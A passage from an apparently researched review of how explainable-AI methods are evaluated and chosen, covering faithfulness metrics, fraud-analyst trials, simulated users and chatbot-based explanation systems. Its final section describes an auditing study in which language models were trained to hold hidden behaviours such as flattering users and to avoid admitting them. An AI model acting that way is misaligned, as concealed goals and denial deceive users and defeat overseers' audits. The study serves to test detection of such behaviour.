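Two papers from 2026 measured the disagreement, though in settings quite different from lending. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to written explanations for a set of common-sense questions. The metrics gave opposite verdicts on 36% to 54% of the questions, depending on which of four language models was used. The average was 48%, close to the 50% expected if each verdict were a coin flip.

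*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features inside a language model by changing the features' strength and comparing the effects with SHAP's attributions. SHAP's ranking of how much the features mattered had a weak but statistically significant correlation with the effects (0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network). Its attributions of which way the features pushed the output did not correlate significantly with the effects (−0.05 for the linear classifier), while the linear classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41. Software that chooses explanation methods could therefore accept or reject SHAP depending on whether it scored only the size of the effects or only their direction.

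### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

Changing a metric's settings can change which explanation method scores best. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) studies a common metric for image explanations. The metric replaces pixels in groups, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and tracks the model's confidence as the image disappears. If the explanation is good, confidence should drop early, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better.

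The evaluator must decide how many pixels to replace at a time, what to replace them with and whether to rescale the attributions first. Wickstrøm and colleagues compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), saliency and KernelSHAP under 18 combinations of options that are common in the literature: three group sizes, three replacements (two kinds of random noise, and blurring) and rescaling on or off.

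With one kind of noise, saliency was the best of the three on handwritten digits, at 20.23 against 23.94 for KernelSHAP and 25.19 for LRP. With blurring instead, LRP went from last to first (19.31, against 22.96 for saliency and 24.87 for KernelSHAP). They next searched for the settings that would most favour each method in turn. On 500 chest X-rays, any of the three could win:

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
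|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

The manipulation didn't work on ordinary photographs or pictures of clothing, where saliency stayed in first place whichever method was being favoured. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) warns that manipulation can also be unintentional. Two careful researchers who copied their settings from different papers could easily publish opposite rankings.

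Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. LRP came out best (0.29, where lower is better), followed by KernelSHAP (0.31) and saliency (0.41), although saliency had won on three of the four datasets with standard settings. But the ranks varied so much between settings (standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.31) that LRP's lead means little. Averaging also takes 18 evaluations instead of one, and somebody still has to decide which settings are reasonable enough to include. As with the Borda count, a method's position depends on which other methods are in the comparison.

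### Proposals for evaluating without a known answer

If real data has no answer key, researchers can make data that does. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on a collection of computer-drawn birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak and wings. To find out how much the wings matter to a model, they redraw the bird without wings and run the model again:

importance of a part = f(whole bird) − f(bird without the part)

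Because the researchers control the drawing, they leave no strange patch behind, and the answer describes the model whether or not it learned the right rule for telling the species apart. They extended the idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series, tested nine common methods and found significant weaknesses.

However, the answer key uses the same formula as occlusion. On the rectangle, with a baseline of (1, 1), the key would be (3, 4). Occlusion would match it, while the Shapley values of (2, 3) would be marked wrong only because they split the interaction between the two inputs instead of counting it twice. Synthetic data removes the unnatural inputs, but someone still has to decide which question the explanation should answer. Also, a method that does well on drawn birds may do badly on loan applications.

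Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, propose a score that needs no answer key. They worry that explanations may work backwards from the model's output, and measure this by

inversion = √[ (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 ]

where R is how closely changes in the attributions follow changes in the output, and F is a measure of faithfulness. Zero is the ideal. To see which methods are vulnerable, they add a feature at test time that tracks the model's output but has no influence on it. A good explanation should give that feature no credit, and on synthetic data LIME and SHAP often gave it some.

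Adding a decoy is a sensible test for a developer who wants to know what the model uses. The score itself is harder to defend. SHAP's contributions have to add up to the prediction minus the baseline output, so they will tend to move with the output even when nothing is wrong. Tan and colleagues also state at one point that a high R means less inversion, although their formula treats it as more. And F is the average effect of masking each feature, weighted by the attributions, which rewards an explanation for naming a single feature. Masking the rectangle's sides changes the area by 3 and 4. An explanation that reports exactly (3, 4) gets (3 × 3 + 4 × 4)/7 = 3.57, while one that gives all the credit to height gets 4. (The real score uses outputs between 0 and 1, but rescaling doesn't change the order.)

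*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines the network's internal computation instead. A network can return the same output for an altered image but compute it differently, and a metric based only on outputs would not detect this. The check requires access to the network's internals.

### What metrics are good for

Metrics are more convincing when they reject explanations than when they rank them. The best-known example, which Zhang and colleagues describe, is a test by Adebayo and colleagues that scrambles a model's parameters and produces the explanations again. The scrambled model has lost what it learned, but some methods returned the same heat maps as before. Those heat maps can't have been showing what the model had learned, however sensible they looked. Judging by the scrambled plots in the 2020 census study, people might well have missed the problem. (The test has settings too,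 and Wickstrøm and colleagues note that its results are sensitive to them.)

Metrics are also quick to compute, and another researcher can repeat the calculation. With its shortcuts, the 2022 AutoXAI could score 25 versions of LIME for robustness in about half a minute. A panel of loan officers could not compare that many in an afternoon, but it is unclear whether the highest-scoring version would help them.

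### The first fraud experiment

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts come closest to answering this question directly. Both are several years old and use transactions from 2019.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with an online retailer whose model estimates the risk that a purchase is fraudulent. The system automatically approves low-risk purchases and declines high-risk ones, and people review the rest. Three analysts who did these reviews approved or declined 1,300 past transactions. They first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six most influential features. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for models made of decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for such models.

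| What the analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

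Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy almost to that level. Accuracy was 6 to 9 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had planned the sample to detect differences of about 15 points. The three explanation methods didn't differ significantly from each other in accuracy.

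The analysts rated LIME lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster, perhaps because one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations.

### The second fraud experiment

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, several of whom were on the first team, thought the set-up had been too far from the analysts' real work. For *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (2022), they went back to the same retailer and the same three analysts, and gave each analyst transactions they hadn't seen before. Each condition had 500 transactions. Only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the real review queue, and the analysts could now pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they could at work.

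The experiment also had two new conditions with fake explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed features that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address. If the analysts did just as well with these, any benefit from real explanations couldn't be due to their content.

The biggest change was to the measure of success. Accuracy treats every mistake as equal, but the retailer loses more from a fraud it misses than from a customer it turns away. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would cost, which they called percent dollar regret. After talking to the analysts, they assumed that

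- a legitimate customer is worth four times the purchase, including later purchases
- a missed fraud costs three times the purchase
- a wrongly declined purchase costs 0.8 times its value, since the customer may pay another way and will probably come back.

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 purchases of $100 each, of which 17 are legitimate. The possible revenue is 17 × $400 = $6,800. If she misses one fraud and declines two good customers, she loses $300 + 2 × $80 = $460. Her regret, the loss as a share of possible revenue, is 6.8%.

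| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Passed to a senior | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
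| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score raised accuracy and saved time. None of the real explanations made a statistically significant difference to regret, accuracy or the other measures of correctness compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter also made the analysts significantly slower. Random features did about as well as real explanations.

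The choice of measure matters because LIME has both the highest accuracy and the highest regret in the table. An analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table. But if fraudulent and legitimate purchases were of similar value, her regret would be about 13%, which is also higher than any in the table.

Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for every case passed to a senior analyst. If the average times include this, as their description implies, about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from passing on fewer cases, and only 6 from quicker reviews.

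The analysts felt more confident when they had an explanation, and they were more likely to say that they had good information. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. A team that chose its explanation method by user satisfaction might have picked LIME, which had the highest regret, although the differences in regret weren't significant.

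### What changed the conclusion

The first experiment suggests that scores harm accuracy and explanations partly repair it, while the second suggests that scores help and explanations add nothing. The new measure can't fully explain this difference, because the results differ even on accuracy alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the share of fraud in the samples is responsible. Analysts who expect most purchases to be legitimate will do badly on a sample where half aren't. But the sample sizes and the options open to the analysts also changed, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. Amarasinghe and colleagues also describe the first experiment's gain from explanations as statistically significant, although the original paper reports that it was not.

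Neither experiment scored its explanations with a faithfulness metric, so neither directly tests whether a better score leads to better decisions. The comparison between random features and TreeSHAP comes close, because randomly chosen features would presumably score very badly on any sensible metric. Yet the analysts lost no more money with random features than with TreeSHAP. They noticed a problem, since they reported less confidence and rated the information much worse, but they didn't pass more cases to a senior colleague.

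There are several reasons not to read this as proof that faithfulness is useless:

- Regret didn't fall significantly when the analysts got the score either, so the experiment may have been too small to detect modest benefits.
- The conditions came in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP the first of the explanations and the fake ones last. By then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations, which would hide the harm that bad ones do.
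- Three analysts are very few, although they were the retailer's provider's entire staff for this work.
- They were experts judging cases where the model itself was unsure. Novices, or developers looking for faults in the model, might get more from the same explanations.

In interviews afterwards, one analyst described giving up on explanations that made no sense, and getting faster as a result. Another carefully double-checked them.

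Trials of explanations need a comparison with the model's score alone, but other trials have left it out. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen levels. The anaesthetists did better with the model's predictions and SHAP explanations than on their own judgement, but the experiment didn't test them with the predictions alone, so SHAP may have contributed nothing.

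More recent evidence is more favorable to explanations, but it comes from a different task. In the 2026 study by Rawshan and colleagues, full attributions helped people predict a model's output, whereas a fraud analyst has to predict fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at predicting a model's output didn't show whether explanations would help with a real decision.

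### Simulated users

A trial like the second fraud experiment takes a lot of expert time. The analysts spent roughly 45 hours on that experiment, not counting the ten-minute additions, to test three methods with one group of settings each. Testing 25 versions of TreeSHAP at the same rate would take over 160 hours.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose a middle course between metrics and trials. They train a second machine-learning model to do the user's task with the same information that a person would see. For the loan, the task might be to say whether a higher income would raise the applicant's score. The procedure is

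1. Collect many cases, each with the applicant's details, an explanation and the right answer, which the researchers get by running the bank's model.
2. Train the simulated user on some of the cases.
3. Test it on the others.
4. Repeat with another explanation method, and compare the accuracies.

If a simulated user does no better at a task with LIME's explanations than without them, the explanations probably contain little that would help a person with that task. Unlike a faithfulness metric, this test starts from a question that somebody wants answered.

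Chen and colleagues tested simulated users on three tasks: predicting a model's output, judging whether raising a feature would raise the output, and detecting faults in training data, including the filled-in missing values from the 2020 study of census data. They compared the results with human studies, some by other researchers and one of their own. Where the simulated users did significantly better with one explanation than with another, people did too. Chen and colleagues recommend simulation only for choosing which methods to test on people, partly because simulated users lack people's cognitive biases. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also concludes that simulated users can't yet replace human studies.

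*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then applied it to the fraud task. Each simulated user trained on 1,000 of the transactions from the second experiment and made decisions on another 500.

| Information | Simulated user's dollar regret | Analysts' dollar regret |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
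| With TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

(The analysts' figure for the score alone differs slightly from the earlier one, probably because of how the two teams processed the data.)

For the simulated users, as for the analysts, no explanation was significantly better than the score alone. Martin and colleagues count this as agreement, and argue that a simulation could have warned the original team to look for better methods before running the trial. This is weak support, because any test too imprecise to detect a difference would have given the same result. The order of the four rows also differs between the columns, with a rank correlation of only 0.2. LIME comes last in both, but the simulated user did best with TreeInterpreter and the analysts did best with no explanation. With gaps this small, though, the order could be chance.

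They also tested the simulated user on pairs of purchases, one that an analyst called fraudulent and one that the analyst didn't. It gave the first a higher risk 68% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the retailer's own fraud score did so 70% to 73% of the time, so the simulation revealed almost nothing extra about how the analysts think.

This is expected from the design, because a simulated user only has to find patterns that lead to right answers. With enough examples, it can learn what usually goes with an attribution of −4 for years in work. An applicant might take the −4 to mean that another year in work would lower her score, but the simulated user won't make that assumption.

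## Letting a language model choose the method from the user's question

A language model can at least read the user's question, whereas metric-based selectors don't take into account what the user wants to know. The refused applicant would type the question in ordinary words, and the language model would match it to an explanation method, call the software that runs the method on the bank's model, and describe the result in a few sentences.

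### The selection problem

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, set out the case for this approach as a chain of premises and conclusions. In outline, it runs:

1. An AI model turns an input x into an output y. An explanation method takes the input and the model and returns an explanation, and different methods may answer different questions.
2. A person who wants an explanation has a specific gap in their understanding, φ, which includes their reason for wanting to fill it. Together with the input and output, this makes up their epistemic state, ω = (x, y, φ).
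3. Only some of the available methods can therefore help. If E is the set of all methods, the helpful ones form a smaller set, E*(ω).
4. People express their uncertainty as a question, but conventional interfaces require them to pick a method. They have to translate one into the other.
5. Designers can't assume that users are able to do this reliably.
6. The method a user picks, ê, may therefore be one that doesn't help: ê ∉ E*(ω).

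Vlases and Morrison call this last situation the selection problem. The argument up to step 3 is fairly safe, although there may be no helpful method, for instance if the applicant asks whether a person reviewed her application.

Step 4 combines two cases because Vlases and Morrison, for convenience, count the developer as the "user" when the developer chooses the method in advance. A refused applicant rarely chooses a method herself. The bank's data scientist usually chooses it for her, and may know the methods well without knowing what the applicant wants to ask.

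Vlases and Morrison propose having software translate the user's question into a choice of method. They describe this as a function from the question to the set of helpful methods, but their own premises imply that the question alone isn't always enough. Two applicants could type the same words, one because she plans to reapply and the other because she suspects discrimination. If no single method helps both, software given only the words can't choose a helpful method for both. Vlases and Morrison partly allow for this by suggesting that the system could ask about the person's goal before choosing.

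### Can users match questions to methods?

The argument depends most on step 5, and the evidence that Vlases and Morrison give for it is indirect. They argue that the XAI Question Bank exists because users can't do the matching themselves, but Liao and colleagues compiled it for designers. In the study of art historians that they cite, some of the bank's questions were hard to tell apart, but this difficulty arose when researchers classified what the art historians had said. They also cite a typology of failed explanations, but an explanation can fail because the user misread it, even if the method was right. They recommend studying whether users' choices are in fact unreliable.

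A more direct test comes from Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. A model had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31 for a higher credit limit, and participants saw three explanations of it:

- a SHAP chart
- a counterfactual
- a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how one person's score would change as a single feature varies.

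Participants answered four questions, including which three features had affected the score most and what Alex could change to get a score of 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four. Participants first used each explanation on its own, then saw all three together and had to decide which to use for each question.

Participants often settled on one explanation they found intuitive and used it to answer several questions. One participant ranked the features by the ICE curves, which don't show importance, and took the ranking as confirmed because the SHAP chart seemed to agree. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and relied only on the curves. This supports step 5, but nine interviews are too few to establish how common the problem is. Participants had also just tried to answer all four questions from each explanation separately, which may have encouraged the habit.

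In the last stage, participants asked a chatbot questions, and its language model chose a suitable method and ran it. This made the right information easier to find, but often didn't correct what people already believed, since choosing the right method for someone's next question doesn't tell them that they misread the last explanation. One participant read about SHAP but still insisted on judging importance from the ICE curves, because the curves also showed the effect of changes.

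### An orchestrator and a recommender

Vlases and Morrison illustrate their solution with a design for medical imaging that has four explanation techniques, each with its own software agent. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies the user's question by type and passes it to the most suitable agent. Users who know which technique they want can select it directly, and everyone else can use a "Smart" mode.

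The paper reports no comparison with users and no figures for how often Gemini chooses the right technique. It therefore shows what such a system could look like, but not that it works. Vlases and Morrison suggest comparing the system with an interface that offers the same techniques without the language model.

*Towards Automated Human-Centered Recommendation of Explainable AI Solutions* describes an earlier system, from 2024, for people who design explanations. Breuer and Albayrak first tried to match users' needs to methods with structured databases, but kept finding cases that didn't fit. They then built a customized version of GPT-4. A designer answers open questions about what the intended readers know about AI and the subject, what they want to ask and what they hope to achieve. The model combines the answers with a database of methods and a file of design principles, then recommends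 both methods and ways to present them.

Breuer and Albayrak tried this approach on two invented cases. In one, cancer doctors wanted to know whether a model's prediction was wrong and how far they could trust it. GPT-4 recommended counterfactuals and feature importance methods such as SHAP, and advised using plain language and medical terms. Breuer and Albayrak consider this a good match because doctors can compare the model's reasons with their own expertise. But neither method shows how often the model is wrong. GPT-4 also suggested showing prediction probabilities or confidence intervals, but only as part of its advice on presentation.

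In the other case, engineers wanted to improve a model that predicts extreme weather. GPT-4 recommended SHAP, LIME and a global surrogate model, and noted that the surrogate model wasn't in the files it had been given. It didn't specify whether the engineers should trust SHAP or LIME if the two disagreed.

Breuer and Albayrak evaluated GPT-4's output by reading it themselves and computing two automatic scores for similarity in meaning. One score was 0.56 and 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the other was about 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5. Both compared GPT-4's design advice with the design principles in its own files, so they mostly show that it followed its instructions. Neither score covered the choice of method, and no doctor or engineer used the resulting explanations.

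### How accurately language models match questions to functions

Conversational explanation systems provide better measurements. Slack and colleagues designed an early one, TalkToModel, for tasks that included predicting diabetes and loan defaults, according to *Conversational Explanations* (2025). It translates each question into a command using a grammar written for the dataset. *CoXQL* (2024) tests this step with a set of questions paired with the correct commands, and warns that a wrong translation can damage users' trust. CoXQL's command for feature attribution includes a slot for the method. A loan applicant who only asks "why?" hasn't named a method, so something else has to fill the slot.

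Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimXAI*, replaced the grammar with a small language model that can call 11 functions. One returns a prediction and the other ten answer questions based on Liao and colleagues' question bank. They tested how often the language model called the right function:

| Test | Questions | Right function |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 462 | 86% |
| Short conversations | 26 | 88% |
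| Long conversations about a model that judges sentiment | 40 | 92.5% |
| Long conversations about a model that predicts heart rate | 31 | 96% |

The accuracy is high, but the three smaller tests don't show that longer conversations are easier. Another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the long conversations, and for some of them it was given the list of functions. Real users won't phrase their questions with those functions in mind. The scores also cover only the choice of function, so a call could count as correct even if it used the wrong income.

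Nguyen and colleagues also found that 93.6% of the written answers for sentiment and 91.5% for heart rate matched what the functions had returned. If mistakes in choosing a function and in reporting its result are independent, about 87% of answers in the sentiment conversations would contain neither mistake (0.925 × 0.936).

An answer that passes both tests can still be misleading, because SimXAI's language model chooses only the question type, not the explanation method. When someone asks the reason for a prediction, SimXAI calls a function for local explanations. Whoever set up the system has already decided whether that function runs LIME or SHAP, and with which baseline. Nguyen and colleagues state that their test doesn't cover whether the underlying explanation is faithful to the model that made the prediction.

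### "What would have to change?"

Suppose the refused applicant types this question. With the small decision tree that Bello and colleagues describe, mistakes are easy to spot because we know the right answer, which is that her credit score must rise from 580 to 600.

*The question is vague.* SimXAI has a suitable function, which suggests how to change an input to get a different result. The function requires her application and the result she wants. The software asks for clarification only when it can't find a required item in the conversation. Here it can find both, so it would answer without asking what she can change or how soon, since the function has no input for either. If she needs the loan this month, she may not be able to raise her credit score in time. She might also want to know whether more income alone would be enough. It wouldn't be, but that is a different question from the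 one the function answers.

*The language model picks the wrong method.* It might treat her question as "Why was I refused?" and run SHAP. Suppose the baseline is an approved applicant with a credit score of 700, an income of $50,000 and one year in work. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the Shapley values are

credit score: −0.83
income: −0.33
years in work: +0.17

The SHAP contributions add up to −1, the difference between approval and refusal. SHAP attributes part of the refusal to income because someone with a good credit score but only one year in work would be refused on Alex's income of $28,000. Alex has six years in work, so this doesn't apply to her. If she reads the list as advice, she may look for a better-paid job, but the tree will refuse her at any income until her credit score reaches 600. Three of the nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed misread SHAP this way,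 taking the direction of each contribution as a guide to what Alex should change.

*The summary is wrong.* Even if the counterfactual software correctly returns a credit score of 600, the language model might write that "a higher credit score and income would strengthen your application". This sounds reasonable, but the counterfactual did not include a higher income. The summary in Dhar and colleagues' hospital example contains a similar mistake.

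The bank can prevent some of these errors by printing the figure of 600 directly from the software and running the model again on every change the summary recommends. A test with a higher income and the same credit score would show that income alone doesn't help. It's harder to detect that the applicant meant something else, because a correct answer to the wrong question would still pass these checks.

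### Whether conversation improves understanding or only confidence

After their interviews, Xuan and colleagues changed the chatbot so that, before replying, it checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot gives the reason and shows another explanation that can. The language model uses a prepared description of each method's purpose, workings and limits, and separate software calculates the numbers and draws the charts.

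They tested it online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves for two applicants. One group had no chatbot, another had a chatbot that only explained the limits of the chart, and a third had the full chatbot. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each applicant. Then everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants, this time without a chatbot. Participants could work out four of the answers from the chart, and for the other six the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

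| Correct answers | No chatbot | Explains limits | Explains limits and shows another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Both chatbots helped, and the full version helped most with the unanswerable questions. People may have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, since about three-quarters of their questions to the chatbots went beyond what the chart could show. But that can't fully explain the improvement, because their answers to the answerable questions about SHAP also improved. People with the full chatbot gave better answers even though they didn't find the explanations significantly easier to understand than the other groups did.

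Xuan and colleagues left out a chatbot that only matched questions to methods because it had done poorly in the interviews, so their experiment can't show how much such a chatbot would help by itself. The experiment tested whether people know what they can't learn from a chart. That is important for the applicant, but it isn't the same as knowing how the model works.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested participants' knowledge of the model more directly. They deliberately trained a GAM on too little data, then asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals with its help. Everyone saw the model's curves. Some could also question a chatbot with access to the model, while the rest had a written list of questions and answers. Participants took the final tests without the chatbot or the list.

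| | Chatbot | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Regions with large errors identified | 34% | 31% |
| Average prediction error (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this, but with about 21 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also made little use of the help. Every group had some help, so the written answers may have been useful too. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that a bank should compare a chatbot with a good page of written guidance before paying for the chatbot.

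A third experiment found a much larger effect on a different measure. Nguyen and colleagues had 30 members of the public use both the original TalkToModel and a version with SimXAI's language model. Participants answered 92.1% of questions correctly with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original, and SimXAI took about half as many messages per correct answer. Both versions used the same explanations, so the improvement came from better conversation. For example, the original could lose track of what "it" referred to. Participants could look up the answers by asking the chatbot, so the experiment measured how well they found information, not what they understood afterwards. It also compared only the two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether either is better than a chart.

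There is less evidence about the verbal summary. The *ContextualSHAP* survey didn't test what people understood from its ChatGPT summaries. Bello and colleagues propose using a language model to phrase explanations for the public, partly to help people accept AI systems, but a persuasive summary could do that without being accurate. Kruschel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which conversational systems improved objective understanding as well as trust, but also a warning by He and colleagues that fluent language may make people feel they understand a model when they don't.

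To measure understanding separately from confidence, researchers could show everyone the same SHAP chart and give one group an accurate summary, another a summary with a mistake, and a third no summary. Participants would predict what the model does when a feature changes and say how sure they are. If the two summaries made people equally confident, their confidence would not indicate whether a summary was right.

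### AI agents with interpretability tools

Researchers also give AI agents explanation tools to investigate other language models. These agents are language models that carry out a task over many steps. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how an agent might combine tools. The agent could train a small classifier to test whether a person's gender can be predicted from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Success would show only that the information is present, so the agent could then alter the activations to find out whether the model uses it.

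In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent uses such tools. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to avoid admitting it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model by chat and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if at least one was right. In most set-ups the agent also had one other tool.

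| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three ways of prompting the model outside normal chat, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a second language model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The unusual prompts helped the agent only after another language model wrote them in bulk. Tools that examined the models' internals helped with some kinds of training but not others. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal good evidence when tested alone and still not help the agent. They attribute this to the agent using the tool too little, failing to separate useful output from noise, or failing to turn the evidence into the right guess. Human users of explanations have similar trouble.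 Each set-up added only one tool, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent could have picked the best one from a full set.

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Agents read the original conversation and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would affect the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that turn a model's activations into descriptions or labelled features.

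None of the tools improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with agents based on language models from three companies, and after an AI agent searched overnight for better prompts and settings. The tools changed the agents' answers, but misled the agents about as much as they helped. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever described one as causing the other. For one tool, an explicit statement of cause appeared for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

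The agents weren't allowed to edit the prompt and run the model again, because that would have given them the answer. The bank has no such restriction, so it can test the applicant's question directly by changing the income and running its model again.
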